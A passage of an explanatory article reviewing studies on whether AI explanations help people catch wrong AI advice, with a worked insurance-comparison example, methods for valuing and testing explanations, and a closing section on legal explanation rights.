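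Other participants got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which didn't reduce overreliance in mazes of any size. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* explains that following the directions was as hard as solving the maze. By contrast, one version of the coloured line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

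People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get the AI's path. They gave up about 17 more credits for the coloured line in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions.

These studies show that an explanation can help people catch errors without forcing them to slow down. But mazes are an unusually favourable case. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, so checking the explanation also checks the answer. Anyone can recognise a wall, and participants had practised with feedback. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that SHAP and similar methods give only a rough idea of what influenced an output and don't necessarily show whether the output is correct.

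### Explanations that can count against the AI

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied explanations that prove much less. Their 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or which profession a short biography described. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI's prediction, while thinking aloud.

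For half of the cases, the AI's prediction came with a feature attribution from LIME. For the other half, it came with an example-based explanation, which showed the two most similar cases in the training data, what the AI had predicted for them and the correct answers. Adding up the published counts for both tasks gives these shares of correct decisions:

| Explanation | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI |
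|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature attribution | 73% | 88% | 40% | 21% |
| Similar cases | 68% | 88% | 49% | 44% |

When the AI was right, people did equally well whether the explanation showed attributions or similar cases. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by about half with attributions but only slightly with similar cases.

The think-aloud recordings suggest why. Participants overruled the AI when they had a strong view of their own, disagreed with how it had used a feature, or saw a sign that the prediction was unreliable. Similar cases could make this unreliability very clear, because participants could see when the AI had got both wrong. Attributions rarely gave such a warning. Highlighted words also drew attention away from the rest of a biography, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading.

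The study is small, and the similar cases came with correct answers, which gave people extra information. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which example-based explanations did worse than attributions. In the mole study, similar photographs didn't protect people from the AI's errors either, but all of them had the diagnosis the AI had given, so they could only support it. The similar cases in the smaller study probably helped because they showed how the AI had done on them, and that evidence could count against the AI.

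An explanation written to defend an answer is less likely to help a person notice an error. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers made about 30% of the details wrong, for example by changing a study's location from Scotland to Canada. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

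The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanations caught fewer errors. The researchers asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Unlike the paragraphs, the explanations didn't give people the original text to compare with the answer.

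More accurate models don't necessarily give reasons that are easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge whether an AI's answers to maths problems were correct. The students were right 80.9% of the time with the AI's justification and 83.6% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then ran a larger test with language models as the readers. The most accurate models tended to write some of the least helpful justifications for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because readers missed more of the errors. Rewording the justifications didn't help unless it added outside information, such as the result of a fact-check.

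### Do people read the explanation or look past it?

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer, usually with an explanation, and decided again. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people who got this test missed it. This was the easiest case, and the AI had agreed with their first answer, so the result doesn't show that they ignored explanations in general. But across all cases, people spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

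Errors that a person shares with the AI are especially hard to catch. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong and participants had also been wrong on their own, they reached the correct answer only 3 out of 47 times when the explanation showed attributions, and 10 out of 40 times when it showed similar cases.

People are more willing to look at evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would use an AI's verdict on each of eight factual claims or do more research. Two source documents were one click away on the same screen. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, 10% to 28% of people clicked.

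Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Written explanations didn't significantly change either figure, but they reduced the share of participants who opened every document from 83% to between 55% and 57%. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much that access protected people from wrong verdicts. Choosing "do more research" also requires less knowledge than giving the correct answer.

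An eye-tracking study shows a similar shift among professionals. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed 16 hospital staff six suggested changes to a shift plan, once with short explanations and once without. With explanations, the typical share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants accepted about the same number of suggestions either way (4.5 against 4.4) and felt about equally confident.

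Some of this shift is due to the extra text to read. The study also didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so its results don't show whether looking less at the schedule led to worse decisions. But an explanation such as "reduction of overstaffing" gives only the purpose of a change. The planner still has to look at the schedule to check that the change achieves it.

### Written reasons and confidence figures

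Showing how confident an AI is can also alert people to possible errors, and a single figure takes little effort to read. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 students who solved visual puzzles about patterns of shapes. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles. Students who read its explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability it gave to each answer.

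An earlier abstract by Cohen, Feng and Bloch called the advantage of displaying probabilities significant, but the current version of the paper reports that the difference is not statistically significant. The two groups also saw predictions from different AI models, and the researchers selected puzzles separately for each group, so the difference might have little to do with displaying probabilities.

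Explanations helped more in a second experiment, in which 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Students who read a language model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its errors, a higher share than students who saw its confidence figures or explanations written by human experts. The model often gave very high confidence to wrong answers, so those figures were a poor guide to its errors.

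Written reasons may have worked better here than with the puzzles because they were easier to check. A reader can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, but has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture, much as people had to trace written directions through the maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, though they note that the experiments also differed in the AI models and in the quality of the explanations. The LSAT prompt also included an instruction to comment on every answer option, which could have helped students see why another option was better. But the experts' explanations covered every option too, so this can't be the whole reason.

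Confidence figures help only if people understand them. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that even well-calibrated figures were not enough on their own, but that presenting them as frequencies helped people adjust their reliance. A frequency might read "right in 8 of 10 cases like this". The hospital staff in Rollwagen and colleagues' study often misread shaded bands that showed how uncertain a forecast was.

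### Checking the deciding feature

If an AI recommends plan A over plan B "because your medicine costs $1,500 a year less," the user can start by checking two medicine prices instead of comparing eight figures. This helps only if they can verify the prices and know how much the difference matters.

Suppose the site used an old price list and plan A now saves only $300 on the medicine. A user who looks up the prices will see that the site's figure is wrong, but may not know whether this changes the recommendation. Plan B is $500 better on everything else, so plan A is worth choosing only if it saves more than $500 on the medicine. The site could therefore write:

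"Plan A is better if it saves you more than $500 a year on your medicine. By our figures, it saves $1,500."

A link could open the relevant line of each plan's price list. The user could then find the error and see that plan B is now better by $200. If they had stopped taking the medicine, they would know without looking anything up that the reason no longer applied.

Other features are harder to check. If the site recommended a plan because its hospitals had better survival rates, few users could verify the rates or say how much money a one-percentage-point difference was worth. The reason may be true and even decisive, but most users would have to trust it.

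Checking the medicine doesn't reveal other errors, such as a hospital that plan A doesn't cover. If only a quarter of the site's errors concern the feature it names, q is 1/4, and with the earlier figures the check is worth up to $50 instead of $200. A user who assumes that the check covers everything may become more confident in a bad recommendation, as could also happen with the true statement about plan B's premium that supported the wrong plan. The site should therefore also list what it hasn't compared.

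None of these experiments tested whether naming the deciding feature helps people catch errors. The maze results make it plausible that it does when the feature is easy to look up. However, the coloured line in the maze showed the whole route, while a medicine's price is only one part of the comparison.

### Expertise

Someone who knows the subject can often check a reason from memory. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study ignored an income prediction because they knew that some truck drivers earn a lot. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of child welfare in which less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior ones tended to look into cases further. Such knowledge may partly explain why wrong advice did less damage to physicians than to lay people in the dermatology experiments.

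Experts can also reject good advice because the AI's reason contradicts what they believe, as the employment counsellors apparently did when the AI cited college education. Caplin, Li and colleagues found that workers made better use of AI help if their confidence matched their accuracy, for example if they were right about 90% of the time when they felt 90% sure.

Experience with AI seems to make people more sceptical, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. Spillner and colleagues looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer and gave a written explanation. This is how often people switched to the AI's answer:

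| Experience with AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 77% | 73% |
| Some | 51% | 37% |

People without AI experience switched to the AI's advice almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. People with experience avoided more of its errors but also turned down more correct advice. In an exploratory analysis, written explanations were significantly less persuasive to people with AI experience, but the researchers didn't test whether experience helped people tell right advice from wrong.

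### Should people answer before they see the advice?

Asking people to answer first makes them think about the case before the AI can influence them. It also gives them less reason to rely on the AI, because they have already done much of the work. Spillner and colleagues summarise several earlier studies. In one, people who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and in another, they performed better. A third, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested answering first along with other ways of making people think. These reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that people in that study also followed correct advice less often. In the exercise experiment, choosing first did not reduce overreliance.

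People can also become defensive of their first answer. The longer Spillner and colleagues' participants had spent on theirs, the less likely they were to change it. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with 27 students, when a student's first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's, the student adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time at the lowest level of confidence in their own answer, but 36% at the highest. Sticking with an answer because of confidence helps if confident people are usually right, but otherwise makes them miss good advice.

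An explanation could be shown at a different time from the AI's answer. Cohen and colleagues showed the 27 students the AI's answer first and added an explanation later. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation appeared. There is no sign that the late explanation prompted them to reconsider, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

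If an insurance site asked users to compare the plans fully before seeing a recommendation, the recommendation would save them little time. The site could instead start by asking which plan they are leaning towards and for details they know best, such as how many months a year they take the medicine. If they prefer plan B for its premium, the explanation can show how much of that saving they would spend on the medicine. Users who haven't seen the medicine prices should be able to answer "I don't know", since a forced guess would give them a position to defend without evidence.

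## How can an explanation be tested before it is used?

Before an insurance site shows users the reasons for its recommendations, it can work out how much any reason could help them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* gives a method for valuing an explanation by how much it improves a decision, regardless of how clear or convincing people find it.

### What an explanation could add at best

The method starts with the possible actions, the possible states of the world and their probabilities, and the payoff u(a, s) from taking action a in state s. It then imagines an ideal user, who knows all the probabilities, draws the right conclusion from whatever they see and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If this user sees the information V, their average payoff is

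R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

Nobody who sees only V can do better on average.

Suppose every user of the site takes a regular medicine. For half of the users, the medicine costs $1,500 a year less under plan A, and for the other half it costs the same under both plans. Plan A is then better by $1,000 for the first half, and plan B is better by $500 for the second. An ideal user who knows these odds but hasn't seen any prices picks plan A, and gains $250 on average compared with picking plan B. An ideal user who has read the price lists picks plan A only when it is better, and gains $500 on average. The price lists are therefore worth $250 to an ideal user.

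An explanation can't raise an ideal user's best payoff above that $500. The site derived the explanation from the plan details and its own recommendation, so an ideal user who sees both already has all the information it contains. An explanation of this kind helps only people who don't make full use of the information in front of them.

The site can run a pilot without explanations to find out what people miss. Suppose everyone in the pilot compares the premiums and picks plan B. Their choices contain no information about medicine prices, so an ideal user who saw only those choices would still gain $250. The price lists would add another $250, the most an explanation could add to what people's choices already reflect. A sentence that gives the difference in the user's medicine costs could add the full $250, while "Plan A covers your doctor" could add nothing because it is equally true for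 both halves.

The last step is to assign explanations at random and measure how much they change people's average payoff. If 80% of the users who read about their medicine pick the right plan, whichever plan that is, they gain $350 on average, while the pilot users gained nothing.

| Value of the explanation | How to calculate it | In this example |
|---|---|---:|
| Theoretical | Ideal user with all the details, minus ideal user who knows only the odds | $250 |
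| Potential, for real users | Ideal user with all the details, minus ideal user who sees only people's unaided choices | $250 |
| Measured | Real users with the explanation, minus real users without it | $350 |

The measured value exceeds the theoretical one because the pilot users did worse than someone who knew only the odds. According to the paper, such a result is a sign of a badly designed task. Here, the site could have gained $250 of the $350 by getting everyone to pick plan A, which is worth that much more on average.

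The paper also works through a medical example of a doctor who reads a chest scan and decides whether to order a biopsy. Using all the available information could raise an ideal doctor's payoff by about a quarter. But the four kinds of explanation tested, including LIME and SHAP, added little information on their own beyond what the doctors' decisions already contained. Those decisions were inferred from written radiology reports, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about real doctors.

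### Why the control group needs an explanation too

*Explanations are a Means to an End* applies the method to two earlier studies. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with an AI's help. This is how much each explanation changed their accuracy:

| Explanation | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highlights on words that mattered to the AI | +10 | 7 to 13 |
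| Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Highlights on random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |

Random highlights carry no information about why the AI reached its answer, yet they produced most of the ten-point gain. Highlighting the right words added at most about three points, and the intervals overlap so much that even those three could be chance. In a trial that compared the real highlights only with no explanation, all ten points would have seemed to come from highlighting the right words. Random highlights may have helped because any highlighting makes the AI look more capable. People were poor at spotting deception by themselves, so following the more accurate AI more often would raise their scores.

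In the second study, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. None of the four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by more than two points. The paper argues that its method would have predicted this, since the explanations added so little to what people could already work out. Such a calculation can save a designer from a hopeless trial, but it can't replace a trial with people, as the seven points from random words show.

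In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 participants to choose the age at which someone should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to collect the most over a lifetime. In ten practice rounds, everyone saw the best age after answering. One group got no explanation, another got text deliberately written to add no information, and the third got useful reasons. Everyone then did ten more rounds without help.

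People who had read useful explanations made smaller errors in those rounds than people who had read empty ones. They also earned higher bonuses than both that group and the group given no explanations. Empty explanations did no better than none. But participants rated the empty and useful explanations equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

In an earlier chess experiment, the same researchers compared empty reasons such as "This move is the most advantageous" with useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation will please users more than none, so giving no explanation is too weak a control.

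Another control is to swap explanations between cases. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasts of a household's electricity use. Language models acting as judges had to estimate how far off each forecast was. They were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one written for a different week. These differences could easily be chance, but both kinds of explanation raised the judges' confidence. When the researchers gave the forecasting model distorted data, the judges caught 30% of the bad forecasts without written explanations and 15% with them. These results may not apply to human judges.

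An insurance site can't simply swap reasons between users, because many would then be false, but it can show a true feature picked at random. The texts should also take about the same time to read. Otherwise, the effect of a pause to think could be mistaken for the effect of an explanation. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), an experiment on hiring decisions, used a loading animation to make one group wait as long as a group that watched the AI's brief reasoning appear.

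### Measures that stand in for decisions

Trials with real decisions are expensive, so researchers often ask people to guess what the AI will answer, or to rate how much they trust it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both substitutes with real decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

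In one experiment, 183 people guessed the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's advice with explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Guessing the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
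| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Nothing in the guessing task's results suggested that showing similar meals would help people catch errors. Trust ratings from the real task were misleading, because people trusted the ingredient list more although it left them worse at noticing mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that guessing the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it.

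Interviews may have the same problem. When 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, most preferred the similar meals, as people had in the guessing task. Talking through an explanation probably made them pay more attention to it than they otherwise would have.

Substitutes also work badly as goals when training a language model to write explanations. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 1,277 people judge whether short social media posts came from a person or an AI. The explanations pointed out features of the text without giving a verdict.

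People were right 50.2% of the time without an explanation. Their accuracy was 55.2% or lower when the model had been trained to judge the posts correctly, to write explanations that people preferred, or to help simulated readers. Training it on real people's decisions raised their accuracy to 63.8%. The researchers collected 21,263 of these decisions, used them to build a second model that predicted how readers would respond to an explanation, and rewarded explanations that were likely to lead readers to the right answer.

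Simulated readers were a poor substitute for real people because the language model used to simulate them already contained too much knowledge. With the original explanations, the model judged 76.4% of the posts correctly, while real people judged 51.3% correctly.

This experiment also comes close to testing which true feature an explanation should show, although its readers had no recommendation to follow or overrule. One AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous". An explanation could accurately point to either the informal emotion, which suggests a human, or the neat contrast, which suggests a machine. Shu and colleagues used a language model to classify the features that explanations pointed to. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the explanations from the method trained on real decisions pointed to machine-like features, compared with fewer than 40% for every other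 method.

### Do people want the explanations that would help them?

Chan's experiments with loans suggest that the number of users who ask for a site's explanations is a poor guide to how good those explanations are. In one experiment, people guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, then said how much they would pay for an explanation. Chan's registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), describes the explanation as one line naming the main feature behind the label. The participants then learned for free that the borrower's two-year gap in employment had been for a training course.

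This information made the explanation more useful, because the explanation could show whether the gap was the main reason for the label. If it was, the AI had probably been too pessimistic. If it wasn't, the course hardly mattered. Yet Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that the amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. Among people who had been walked through the reasoning, it rose by 23.7%. Everyone named a price first without the extra information and then with it, so some of the fall could come from being asked twice. But the rise in the guided group suggests that most people didn't see how the two pieces of information fitted together.

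In the lending experiment described earlier, which involved real $10,000 loans, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. People whose bonus depended on repayment were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to a summary of the paper by Chan. Low demand for an explanation can therefore mean that people would prefer not to know what it reveals, such as discrimination against a borrower.

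A trial that shows everyone an explanation will also overstate its effect if the site then puts it behind a link that few people open. A site that plans to use a link should test the link and include everyone who could have clicked it in the results.

### Scoring the statements without asking anyone

Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, propose a score that needs no new participants. It asks whether the recommended item has the feature that the explanation names and whether the user likes that feature. The score comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell signals from noise from a mere tendency to say yes:

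A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of real signals that the system reports, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of non-signals that it reports as signals. The formula applies when H is at least as large as F. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With H = 0.9 and F = 0.2, the score is about 0.91.

Son and Bolton scored four sets of 30 film explanations. In the strict version of the scoring, an explanation has to be right about both the film and the user.

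| How the system picked the feature | Strict score |
|---|---:|
| At random | 0.532 |
| True of the film, ignoring the user | 0.875 |
| Liked by the user, ignoring the film | 0.874 |
| True of the film and liked by the user | 0.967 |

True features chosen without regard to the user still scored high, partly because many matched the user's tastes by chance. The researchers counted a feature as liked if it belonged to a film the user had given at least three stars, which is an easy standard to meet.

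The score can filter out false and off-topic statements, but not arbitrary ones. "Plan A covers your doctor" would pass both checks, because it is true and the user cares whether their doctor is covered. But the score does not take plan B into account. A designer could add a third check, which asks whether plan A would still win if the plans tied on this feature. The designer could answer that using the difference calculation for the two plans.

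### A test for the insurance explanations

The site cannot calculate how people will react to a reason, so it still needs to run a trial. Participants would be assigned a set of needs and asked to choose between pairs of plans. Because the needs are assigned, the researchers would know which plan in each pair is better, and they would pay participants more for choosing it. One group would see only the recommendation, a second would also see an arbitrarily chosen true feature of the plan, and a third would instead see the recommendation with the deciding feature. Everyone would get some right and some wrong recommendations without knowing which were which.

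The explanations for wrong recommendations should also be true. Otherwise, the trial would confuse the effects of slanted reasons with those of false ones. With the two plans, for example, the site could wrongly recommend plan B because it has no data on the medicine. By the site's figures, plan B leads by $500 and the premium is the deciding feature, so an explanation that cites the premium would be true.

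| Group | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | "We recommend plan A." | "We recommend plan B." |
| Arbitrary feature | "We recommend plan A because it covers your doctor." | "We recommend plan B because it covers your doctor." |
| Deciding feature | "We recommend plan A because your medicine costs $1,500 a year less than under plan B." | "We recommend plan B because its premium is $600 a year lower than plan A's." |

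In the final wording, the two kinds of reason should have the same length and amount of numerical detail. The deciding feature should vary between pairs, so that participants can't learn to check only the medicine. Participants should be able to open the full plan documents, and the researchers should record which ones they open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment that likewise combined different explanations with right and wrong advice. After each decision, its participants also reported whether they had relied on the AI's verdict, its explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. The same question would be useful here.

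An explanation does harm if fewer people pick the better plan with it than with the recommendation alone. After right recommendations, this would mean that the reason made people doubt good advice. After wrong ones, it would mean that the reason made bad advice more convincing. An average can hide the second kind of harm, as in the mole study. These results are invented:

| Group | Better plan chosen, recommendation right | Better plan chosen, recommendation wrong | Average if the site is right 80% of the time |
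|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Arbitrary feature | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| Deciding feature | 85% | 40% | 76% |

The arbitrary reason raises the average by a point, although it leaves people much worse at rejecting bad advice.

Comparing the two kinds of reason is just as important. If both groups do better than the group without explanations by the same amount, the gain came from seeing any reason at all, as it may have with the random highlights. Showing the deciding feature could also do harm if "its premium is $600 a year lower" leads more people to accept plan B than the recommendation alone does. The site would then have to say that it hasn't counted the medicine, and test that wording too.

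If each person in such a trial judged one wrong recommendation, the trial would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30%. Giving each person several cases would reduce that number, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

### What the law asks for

Legal rights to an explanation mostly cover decisions that organisations make about people, and they require the real reasons rather than the most useful ones. The US credit rules discussed earlier require the principal reasons a lender relied on. EU data protection law, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation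 of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions with serious effects. The Act, passed in 2024, set a starting date of August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for this group. A true feature picked at random would not meet these standards unless it happened to be one of the main reasons. "Plan A covers your doctor" might meet them if coverage contributed most to the plan's score, even if it doesn't help the user choose. A comparison site that leaves the choice to the user probably falls outside all three rules.
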